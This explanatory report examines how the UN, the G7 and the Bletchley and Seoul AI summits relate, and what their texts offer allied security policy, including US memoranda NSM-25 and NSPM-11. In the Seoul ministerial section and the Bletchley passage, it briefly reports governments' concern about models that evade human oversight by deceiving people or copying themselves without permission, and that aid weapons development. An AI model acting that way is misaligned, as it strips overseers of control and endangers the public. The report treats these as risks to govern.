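# How the UN, the G7 and the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits fit together, and what they offer allied security policy

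## The four forums and their main documents

International AI governance is the loose set of meetings, agreements and bodies through which governments try to settle how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Four forums have shaped it since 2023: the United Nations (UN), the Group of Seven (G7), the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023) and the AI Seoul Summit in South Korea (May 2024). In each, governments discuss AI and issue joint texts. The two summits are part of a series that continued in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026.

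All seven G7 states belong to the UN and took part in both summits, so the same governments often discuss the same subject in several forums. The UN's texts concentrate on developing countries' access to AI, the G7's on the conduct of companies, and the summits' on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

An AI model that helps a terrorist group make a biological weapon threatens everyone, including allies (states with a defence treaty between them). Allied governments would cope better with such threats if they shared tests, warnings and rules on access. How much the forums can help with this depends on what kind of body each one is and what its texts require. None of the four forums' AI texts described below legally binds a state or a company.

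### How each forum works

The UN is the only one of the four forums with a founding treaty, a permanent staff and a fixed membership of 193 states. Its AI work runs mainly through the General Assembly, where every member has one vote. One or more states sponsor a draft resolution and negotiate it with the rest. The Assembly then adopts it without a vote unless a member asks for one. It adopted all three AI resolutions described below without a vote. To get that result, a sponsor needs wording that the United States, China and Russia can all tolerate.

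The UN Charter lets the General Assembly study, discuss and recommend, but the Assembly's resolutions do not bind members. *Why Have Resolutions of the UN General Assembly*, published by E-International Relations, notes that critics have long dismissed it as a talking shop for this reason. The Security Council can bind members, and it debated AI in September 2025, but the UN texts that matter here all come from the Assembly.

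The G7 is much less of an institution than the UN. Its members are the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and it has no legal existence or permanent secretariat, according to the French foreign ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). The European Union attends every summit but does not count as one of the seven and never holds the presidency (Malay Mail, 2026). The presidency passes to a different member each year, and the country holding it sets the agenda, hosts the meetings, pays for the work and decides which outsiders to invite. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, ministers and the leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, negotiate the texts before the leaders arrive. France, which held the presidency in 2026, ran seven ministerial tracks and almost 60 working groups.

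G7 leaders publish documents that all of them accept, and their June 2026 summit at Évian produced nine, according to the French policy institute IDDRI. The G7 has no secretariat, so its work depends heavily on whoever holds the presidency, and a project can fade from one year to the next. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the Évian leaders' texts left out the G7's own Hiroshima AI Process, even though work on its company reporting scheme had moved forward only a month earlier. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027.

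The summit series is even more loosely organised. It has no charter or members, and the host government decides whom to invite. For Bletchley, the UK government set five objectives two months ahead, published a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI, and brought together about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. South Korea and the UK co-chaired the Seoul summit. Each joint text lists only the governments that agreed to it, and the signatories have differed between documents from the same summit.

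### What force the texts have

A treaty is the strongest kind of text in this field. A government signs it, then ratifies it, often after a vote in parliament, and the state takes on the legal duties only once it has ratified. None of the four forums has produced an AI treaty, but the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories once Albania signed in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Ratification can come long after signing. The EU signed in September 2024 and ratified in May 2026, as the Dutch Treaty Database's page on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows.

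A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation. Resolution 78/265 of March 2024 uses typical wording. Its draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), "encourages" states to support testing of AI systems before release and "calls upon" them to give up systems that nobody could operate in compliance with human rights law. A state that ignores these provisions breaks no law. However, the Assembly does have authority over the UN's own organisation, and can create a body, give it a task and decide where it meets.

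A leaders' declaration is a joint political statement by heads of state and government. In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, the leaders use wording such as "affirm", "support" and "strive to promote". A government that goes back on such a statement damages its reputation at most, and the next government may not feel bound by it.

Only the host is answerable for the text of a chair's summary, such as the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). According to the British chair, "multiple participants" suggested that voluntary commitments would in time need a legal footing, and an unnamed participant proposed that governments should presume certain models dangerous until their makers prove them safe. Chairs like the form because they can include ideas that would not survive a negotiation. But because the text isn't negotiated, an ally cannot hold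 another ally to anything in it.

The G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI rather than for states, and each company decides whether to follow it.

An informal group of rich democracies can change what other states do without a treaty, but it needs to back its text with some pressure. The French foreign ministry lists the Financial Action Task Force among the G7's achievements. The task force's standards against money laundering are not a treaty, yet most countries have written them into national law, largely because banks grow wary of places on the task force's public lists. The G7 has not so far put that kind of pressure behind its AI code.

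### Autumn 2023: the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration

The first two founding documents appeared within three days of each other. Japan, which held the G7 presidency in 2023, launched the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on advanced AI, at the leaders' summit in Hiroshima that May. CAIDP, a Washington-based centre on AI and digital policy, sets out the dates of the process in *Hiroshima AI Process*. On 30 October the leaders issued a statement (G7, 2023) welcoming eleven guiding principles and an eleven-point code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. They called on developers to commit to the code, promised to update both documents as the technology changed, and told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year.

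The European Commission's *G7 Leaders’ Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) describes the code as voluntary. A policymaker close to the talks told Michael Frank, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, that binding international rules on AI were unlikely any time soon. According to this account in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, the code was meant to give governments a common language for more ambitious proposals later, starting with like-minded allies and then extending to other countries.

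The Bletchley Declaration followed on 1 November 2023, issued by 28 countries and the EU. New Zealand joined a year later. The UK government published the short text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its core is a paragraph on frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrow systems that could do comparable harm. Because the definition compares models with the most advanced ones of the day, its threshold rises as the technology improves.

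The governments warned that people may deliberately misuse such models, and that developers may lose control of models that do not do what humans intend. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation that AI could amplify. They saw a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said that companies developing frontier models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

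The signatories made modest commitments. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again in 2024. Each would develop its own risk-based policies, collaborating "as appropriate" and accepting that national approaches may differ. The declaration contains no limit on any model, no duty to report anything and no procedure for dealing with a country that does nothing. Its value lay more in who had agreed to its account of the risks. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) lists both the United States and China among the signatories.

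### The dispute over inviting China

China's place on that list was controversial in Britain. Liz Truss, a former Conservative prime minister, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security, and that Britain should be working on AI with its allies. Sunak replied that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

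The two were partly arguing about different things. There is little risk in joining a rival in a statement that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and the statement is more valuable if the rival signs it, since an accident with a Chinese model would also affect other countries. Sharing test methods and results is riskier because they can show an adversary what a model can do and where its safeguards fail.

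The British hosts held a broader meeting on the first day of the Bletchley summit and a smaller one on the second. China took part on the first day and agreed to the declaration. On the second day, the smaller group discussed government testing of new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among that day's participants, which were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the UK, along with companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

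Frank, at CSIS, judged that including China had been good for AI safety because it gave the two sides a common vocabulary for shared interests. The British chair reported that many participants agreed the risks required them to look "beyond traditional groupings". Both views seem right for the first day's business, but the work closest to security policy had already gone to a group made up almost entirely of US treaty allies and close partners (states that cooperate with the US on security without a defence treaty).

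### Seoul, May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the leaders of the same eleven participants agreed the next founding text, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Asia Business Daily reported that Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, thought it significant because it raised to the level of leaders what ministers had agreed at Bletchley. The declaration also widened the subject by treating safety, innovation and inclusivity as three related goals, and it noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises by AI companies.

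The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is more practical. In it, the eleven declared an ambition to develop an international network "among key partners" for the science of AI safety. They had in mind the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The possible joint work reads like an outline of allied cooperation. It "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and limits, monitoring safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations.

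A day later a wider group of ministers, from 27 countries and the EU, agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China, Brazil and Ireland had backed the Bletchley text but did not sign this one, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The ministers were more specific about security than the Bletchley signatories. They described two kinds of severe risk: a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe without mitigation, with proposals to follow before the next summit in France. This is the closest either summit came to a shared threat assessment among governments, though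 the ministers did not set any thresholds.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 is easy to confuse with another AI summit held there that September. The September summit dealt with the use of AI by armed forces and was part of the series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea had started in February 2023. The texts of the May summit concern civilian models and do not set rules for armed forces.

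### The General Assembly's resolutions

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each brought a resolution to the UN in 2024. The United States went first, with a draft dated 11 March that listed 55 sponsors, not including China. The American representative told the Assembly that US diplomats had consulted more than 120 countries. The Assembly adopted the draft without a vote on 21 March as resolution 78/265, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The text promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which in UN usage has economic, social and environmental dimensions.

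China followed on 1 July with resolution 78/311 on capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries to acquire skills, infrastructure and institutions. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) describes its aim as raising the technological capabilities of developing countries. In the text itself, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), members call for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" and for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The second phrase is in tension with the export controls that the United States and some allies place on advanced chips, though the resolution is a recommendation and does not oblige them to lift any. Still, it gave Beijing a text to cite that had passed without recorded opposition.

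Both resolutions leave out military AI. The American text's definition of a safe, secure and trustworthy system covers only "the non-military domain", and China's resolution contains a similar limit.

The UN then moved from setting principles to creating bodies. In September 2024 an advisory group appointed by the Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue. World leaders took up both ideas on 22 September in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a broader resolution, the Pact for the Future. Spain and Costa Rica then led negotiations on the details. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. As before,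 the Assembly limited both to non-military matters.

The Global Dialogue is open to all member states. It meets once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics. The meeting normally produces a summary written by the co-chairs rather than a negotiated text.

The United States no longer supported the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance by the time it formally launched in New York on 25 September 2025. The day before, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China backed the Dialogue and warned against leaving AI governance to a club of wealthy nations. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* concludes that Washington's rejection substantially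 reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance, since global rules mean little without the country that leads in the technology.

### The first Global Dialogue

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The United Nations (2026) announced four themes: AI's opportunities and implications; bridging AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. Delegations came from 163 of the 193 member states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including over 60 ministers. The UN Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report on the first day. The United States attended at working level, and its representative spoke about adoption and economic growth.

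The Dialogue produced a Co-Chairs' Summary with four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The first is that AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit. The third is that human rights, above all the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Although safety was one of the Dialogue's four themes, none of these areas deals specifically with testing frontier models, warning other states of incidents or keeping dangerous capabilities from hostile groups.

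That result fits what governments had asked for. The UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other contributors put safety first. Experts who reviewed the meeting later that month were divided. Several saw it as developing countries' first real chance to influence AI governance, and some credited the Scientific Panel with bringing safety and security into a UN discussion that had been mostly about access. Others found the talk abstract and the way forward unclear.

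The Dialogue is useful to allied governments mainly as a place to exchange views with the many states that attend neither the G7 nor the summits. Allied governments can hardly use it to coordinate security policy, because China and Russia are entitled to take part and the mandate excludes military AI.

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs come from Saint Kitts and Nevis and from South Korea, a US ally that has co-chaired one AI summit. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because resolution 79/325 requires them to hold negotiations among governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the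 Dialogue continues.

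## Which states are allies, and what they would coordinate

A defence treaty separates an ally from a partner. Diplomats call both "like-minded", a term with no legal meaning. Most companies that build frontier models are American, so alliances with the United States matter most here. According to Brookings, the United States formed the main ones early in the Cold War: NATO in 1949, treaties with Japan and with Australia and New Zealand in 1951, and one with South Korea in 1953.

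In the Lieber Institute's *A Tale of Tenacity, Tensions, and Ambiguity*, the legal scholar Erika de Wet examines five defence arrangements in the Indo-Pacific and finds that none obliges a state to come to another's military defence. Under the ANZUS treaty, for example, Australia, New Zealand and the United States each promise to "act to meet the common danger" in line with their own constitutional processes. De Wet reads this as essentially a duty to consult and to consider a response. It also applies only after an armed attack. Such a clause does not entitle an ally to use an American AI model, or to be told when a model causes harm.

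Governments can make a separate agreement to share technology, as Australia, Britain and the United States did with AUKUS. Its members share capabilities, above all the technology for nuclear-powered submarines. De Wet points out that AUKUS is not a mutual defence alliance in law, because its members do not pledge to help each other if attacked.

Countries without a treaty are also sometimes called allies. The United States designates some countries, including Israel and Kenya, as Major Non-NATO Allies. The Stimson Center's *Assessing American Alliances Interactive Map Guide & FAQ* distinguishes this status from real alliances because it carries no defence commitment. By the treaty test, Israel and Kenya are partners. New Zealand is harder to classify. Washington suspended its ANZUS obligations to New Zealand in 1986, after New Zealand refused to let nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered warships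 into its ports, and the two have cooperated on different terms since.

### Singapore, South Korea, India and China

Four other states show how little a country's place in the AI forums depends on its alliances.

| State | Defence treaty with the US | G7 member | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
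| Singapore | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| China | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Singapore is not a US treaty ally, but many observers consider its security partnership with Washington one of the strongest in the region, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Singapore Relations* (2026). American forces use a naval base, a ship repair facility and an airfield there, and more than 1,000 Singaporean military personnel are at bases in the United States. Since 2023 the two governments have held a yearly dialogue on emerging technologies, including AI. Singapore also has a 1971 arrangement with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Malaysia, under which the five countries promise only to consult immediately if someone attacks Singapore or Malaysia.

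China is Singapore's largest trading partner, and Singapore has warned against efforts to contain China. Singapore is therefore probably easier to bring into joint testing than into export controls aimed at China. Even so, it has joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for information technology.

South Korea is an ally by any definition, though it is outside the G7. It and Japan are both allies of the United States but not of each other. They have no mutual defence treaty, and both claim the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. De Wet writes that if the dispute escalated, one American alliance could in an extreme case be triggered against another. Yet the three countries have had a missile-warning arrangement since 2022. It is a useful precedent for AI because two states with no defence treaty between them agreed to share urgent information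 alongside a common ally.

India is a frequent guest at G7 summits and hosted the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. It works with the United States, Japan and Australia in an informal security grouping called the Quad, but it has no defence treaty with the United States and has long bought weapons from Russia, so it is a partner rather than an ally. As a guest at the G7, India can join the discussion, but the seven members decide what they publish in their own name.

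Signing the same AI statement is poor evidence that two governments would trust each other with anything sensitive. China is neither an ally nor a partner of the United States, but it signed the Bletchley Declaration, and according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) it became a co-sponsor of the American resolution at the General Assembly. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not join their agreement.

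### How the memberships overlap

All seven G7 states are among the ten that signed the Seoul Declaration, along with Australia, Singapore and South Korea. All ten are also among the 28 states on the UK government's list for the Bletchley Declaration, and all 28 belong to the UN. The EU joined both declarations but is a non-voting observer at the UN.

The share of allies falls as the groups get larger. In the G7, all six other members have a defence treaty with the United States. Among the Seoul Declaration's signatories, all of the other nine countries except Singapore do. At Bletchley, 12 of the other 27 countries were allies under NATO or the Pacific treaties. The total is 14 if it includes Brazil and Chile, which belong to the Rio Treaty, an old defence pact for the Americas that the Stimson Center also treats as an alliance. The remaining 13, including Switzerland, Ukraine and China,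 had no defence treaty with the United States at the time.

Twenty-seven countries and the EU supported the ministers' statement at Seoul, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). All of those countries except Mexico and New Zealand had already signed at Bletchley.

None of these groups matches an existing alliance. Only nine of NATO's 31 members at the time were on the Bletchley list, and most of the rest, including Poland, took part only through the EU. Four American allies that had signed at Bletchley (the Netherlands, the Philippines, Spain and Türkiye) were not among the leaders who agreed the Seoul Declaration, though Singapore was. The hosts seem to have chosen countries for their weight in AI, or for regional balance, at least as much as for their alliances. To agree on something that all of them will carry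 out, such as an export rule, the United States and its allies will need to bring in many governments that were on neither the Bletchley list nor the Seoul Declaration.

### The count of seven and 118

UN officials often cite different figures for these memberships: seven countries take part in every major AI initiative, and 118 take part in none. The Secretary-General's advisory body published the figures in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

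The advisory body picked seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich economies, from 2019
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies, also from 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024
- a 2022 ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group
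- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the Bletchley Declaration of 2023
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024

It counted a country as a party to an initiative only if the country itself had endorsed the relevant text, so membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough. Of the UN's 193 members, seven were parties to all seven initiatives, 24 to between three and six, 44 to one or two, and 118 to none.

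The seven members of the G7 are the only countries party to all seven initiatives in the sample. No other country could be, because the sample includes a statement by G7 ministers. Only two countries outside the group are party to the other six.

The figure of 118 also depends on the sample. The advisory body left out the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and both of the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI. The Assembly adopted those resolutions without a vote, so if the body had included either resolution and treated consensus as endorsement, the number of countries in none of the initiatives would have fallen to about zero. It disclosed the exclusions in a footnote, but later accounts often omit them. *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, from the UN's department for economic and social affairs (UN DESA), describes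 the 118 simply as "not part of any major AI governance initiatives".

In the African group, 48 of 54 countries were in none of the seven initiatives, as were 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one Eastern European country was in none of them, and every country in the group of Western European and other states was in at least one. The governments outside all seven had little part in writing the best-known texts on AI, even if they later accepted UN resolutions on it.

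The advisory body used the count to argue for a larger UN role. On security, it argued that incidents can cross many jurisdictions and that a small club of countries cannot detect or respond to all of them. It also argued that talks between countries that are not like-minded could prepare them to cooperate on safety standards and in a global crisis. Both points seem fair, but they support a wide forum only for general discussion and emergency contacts.

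### Six things to coordinate

Coordinated national security policy has six parts: threat assessment, testing, warnings, access and joint development, export controls, and limits on military use.

Threat assessment comes first because the other parts depend on it. Governments compare what they know about how attackers could use AI and which models could escape human control, and try to agree on which dangers are most serious. For example, a government that doubts a model could help anyone build a biological weapon has little reason to restrict that model.

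Allied institutes run the same tests or accept each other's results, so that several governments can act on one finding. If a test reveals a dangerous ability, a model causes a serious incident or someone steals a model, the government that finds out first has to warn the others quickly enough for them to protect themselves.

Access concerns who may use a powerful model that its developer or a government has restricted. The G7 governments discussed access to restricted American models in 2026. Joint development goes further, with allies building an AI system together or running the same one in their armed forces and intelligence agencies.

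Export controls are limits on selling advanced chips, the machines that make them and sometimes AI models. They work badly if one ally blocks a sale that another allows. Limits on military use are promises about what armed forces will not let AI do, such as deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Allied forces that fight together need to know what each other's AI systems are allowed to do.

These six parts require very different amounts of trust. A public promise, such as a limit on military AI, carries much less risk than sharing test results, as did inviting China to Bletchley. There is no obvious reason for one forum to handle all six.

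### The American memorandum of October 2024

The clearest attempt to combine these parts into a single national policy was NSM-25, a presidential order to US agencies dated 24 October 2024. The order, titled *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security, and to build international rules with allies and partners. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* called it by far the most comprehensive account yet of American security policy on AI.

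Biden kept the first three parts largely national, at least in the public text (there was also a classified annex). Intelligence officials were to look for foreign attempts to steal American AI and for weak points in its supply chain. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It would check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, or act harmfully on their own. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department would run classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks. Warnings were to go to the developer, the president and other US agencies, with no duty to warn allies.

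CSIS thought Biden's memorandum helped allies understand existing US export controls, though it set none itself. When Washington restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, it mainly cited China's military and weapons of mass destruction. Some allies thought this was not reason enough to reverse 25 years of trade policy. The memorandum gave them a fuller explanation by citing the strategic importance of frontier AI itself. Biden left military limits to a companion framework, which bars agencies from using AI to remove the human from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

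Allies had their largest role in joint development. In section 4.1(h), Biden wrote that the United States "must invest in and proactively enable" the joint development and deployment of AI with "select allies and partners". Section 4.1(i) turned this into a task for the Pentagon. Within 150 days, working with the State Department and the Director of National Intelligence, it had to study whether more joint development and shared use was feasible. The study was to include:

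- a potential list of suitable countries
- a list of bilateral and multilateral forums for approaching them
- ideas for joint projects
- ways to test jointly developed systems at the right level of secrecy
- existing programmes and agreements to build on

Defence and intelligence agencies also had to consider the barriers to sharing AI models with allies when they revised their own rules.

Biden asked the Pentagon for a study but did not promise to share anything. He did not name any country or require the Pentagon to publish the result. He also let the Pentagon propose which forums to use, and the word "select" suggests small groups.

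In section 5, on international rules, Biden gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting shared norms on AI. The strategy had to cover relations with allies and partners, guidance on dealing with competitors, and an approach to working in institutions such as the UN and the G7. The norms had to be "as consistent as possible" with two domestic texts, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the White House rules for how agencies use AI. The same requirement applied to the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the OECD principles, the American resolution at the General Assembly (listed under its draft number, A/78/L.49) and other frameworks that Washington supported. Section 5 gives the US-led Political Declaration on military AI as an example of these other frameworks.

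The Bletchley and Seoul declarations are not on the list, though the White House cited both summits in its fact sheet the same day. Their absence fits the way Biden divided the work in the memorandum, with norms going through the UN and the G7 and joint projects through whichever smaller groups the Pentagon thought suitable. But it may mean little, since the list was open-ended.

### What became of the memorandum

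Alston & Bird's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI* gives 21 February 2025 as the due date for the State Department's strategy, and the Pentagon's study was due a month later. Biden left office on 20 January, before either deadline. By the time the strategy was due, Donald Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, one of the texts the strategy was supposed to match. The State Department does not appear to have published a strategy, though officials may have written one for internal use.

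On 23 January 2025 Trump told senior advisers to review every policy and action taken under the revoked order and to identify any that conflicted with the new administration's aims, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the review covered NSM-25, because Biden had written the memorandum to carry out part of that order. It remained formally in force for more than sixteen months, though its future was uncertain.

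Trump ended NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance in one sentence. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them too dependent on single suppliers.

Experts disagree somewhat about how much US policy on AI and national security changed from Biden to Trump. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect US security agencies. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, points to a shift in testing. Biden's approach relied on voluntary tests through a civilian standards body and pressed for shared international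 norms, while Trump's brings testing inside the security agencies and makes it a condition of their contracts.

The break is sharper for allies than Horowitz's phrase suggests. The public text of Trump's memorandum contains no plan for joint development with other countries and does not mention the UN or the G7. Only section 4(e) mentions allies. In it, Trump told the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI that threatens the United States, and told the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for engaging allies and partners and sharing the findings "as appropriate". The strategy has no deadline, though many of the memorandum's other tasks have deadlines of 90 or 120 days.

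The provision does cover threat assessment, a part of coordinated policy that Biden had mostly left to individual countries. An ally that received American findings on Chinese models could use them in its own decisions on testing or exports. But Trump's wording also covers foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten US economic security or competitiveness, and it does not exempt allies. American intelligence agencies could read it to include a European law that burdens American AI companies, in which case the threat assessments would cover some of the allies receiving them.

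## How the forums' texts build on one another

Governments rarely start an AI text from a blank page. They refer to what they or others have already agreed, and one forum's text can relate to another's in four ways:

- Governments cite a text when they mention it without taking a position, usually with a verb like "note" or "acknowledge".
- They endorse it when they put their own political weight behind it, with "support" or "welcome".
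- They hand over a task when they ask another body to do a piece of work, sometimes by a date.
- They duplicate a text when they cover the same ground again, often without mentioning it.

Citing a text takes a government almost no effort. Handing over a task is more useful for allied security policy, because allies can check later whether anyone did the work.

### References among the founding texts

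The G7 (2023) leaders ended their statement of 30 October, issued before the Bletchley summit, by saying that they looked forward to it. In the same statement, they told their ministers to write the wider Hiroshima policy framework with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and to consult governments outside the group.

The Bletchley Declaration does not name the G7 in return. It refers five times to existing forums and "other relevant initiatives" without naming any of them. Its closest reference to the G7 is a line about cooperating on "common principles and codes of conduct". The G7 had published a set of principles and a code of conduct two days earlier, so the diplomats at Bletchley will have understood the reference. The wording probably stayed vague because China, India and Brazil had played no part in writing the code, and naming it would have meant asking them to approve it.

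General Assembly resolution 78/265 does not mention the G7 or Bletchley, which is more striking because all seven G7 states sponsored the draft. It takes note of several UN initiatives, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the Secretary-General's advisory body. Members also declare that the UN system "uniquely contributes" to global consensus on AI, and they want to prevent "fragmentation" in how the world governs it.

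The UN resolution repeats much of the G7's Hiroshima code. It encourages governments to support testing before release, reporting of vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards, and watermarks on AI-generated content. The code contains all three, and its passage on watermarks is nearly identical. The G7 leaders also used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in October 2023. Joe Biden put it in the title of an executive order the same day, and American diplomats later put it in the title of the UN resolution. The G7 therefore got the whole UN membership to accept some of its ideas, but the resolution does not name the G7 as their source.

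The leaders at Seoul cited other texts by name much more freely. In their declaration, which the Australian government reproduces in full, they endorse the Hiroshima code by "supporting the operationalisation" of it, meaning that they want companies to put it into practice. They use a weaker verb, "note", for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They "welcome" the Assembly's resolution and credit it with having "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards". Ramage (2024), in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, saw the beginnings of a common framework among governments in these developments. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the same summit that AI needed "universal guardrails".

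A day later the wider group of ministers agreed a statement that does not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7 or the OECD. The ministers instead cited binding law on chemical and biological weapons. They affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the treaties banning those weapons and with Security Council resolution 1540, which since 2004 has obliged every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups. For security policy, this may be the most useful reference in any of the founding texts, because it connects a new danger to duties that states already have.

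The table shows how governments treated each forum's work in six of these texts. The last row covers the resolution that created the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

| Text | The G7's Hiroshima work | UN work on AI | The AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 leaders' statement, October 2023 | Endorsed | Not mentioned | Bletchley cited |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Hinted at | Not mentioned | Further summits promised |
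| UN resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Partly duplicated, not mentioned | Several initiatives cited | Not mentioned |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Code endorsed | Resolution 78/265 endorsed | Bletchley endorsed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Bletchley endorsed |
| UN resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Not mentioned | Six resolutions cited, tasks given to UN bodies | Not mentioned |

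In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asks its new panel for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", which the summits' International AI Safety Report was already providing. The resolution gives G7 members one opportunity to bring up the Hiroshima code, because it lists the "interoperability and compatibility" of different approaches to governance among the Dialogue's subjects.

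In these texts, none of the four forums assigned a task to another. The General Assembly gave work to UN bodies, and the G7 turned to the OECD. The ministers at Seoul planned to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the next summit in the series.

### How the G7's texts reach other countries

The OECD comes closest to being a permanent staff for the G7's AI work. It attended as a partner when the G7 digital ministers met in September 2023, before the G7's code of conduct existed (G7, 2023). It now runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire through which organisations publish how they apply the code. The OECD has dozens of members, so member governments outside the G7 can work on the code through it.

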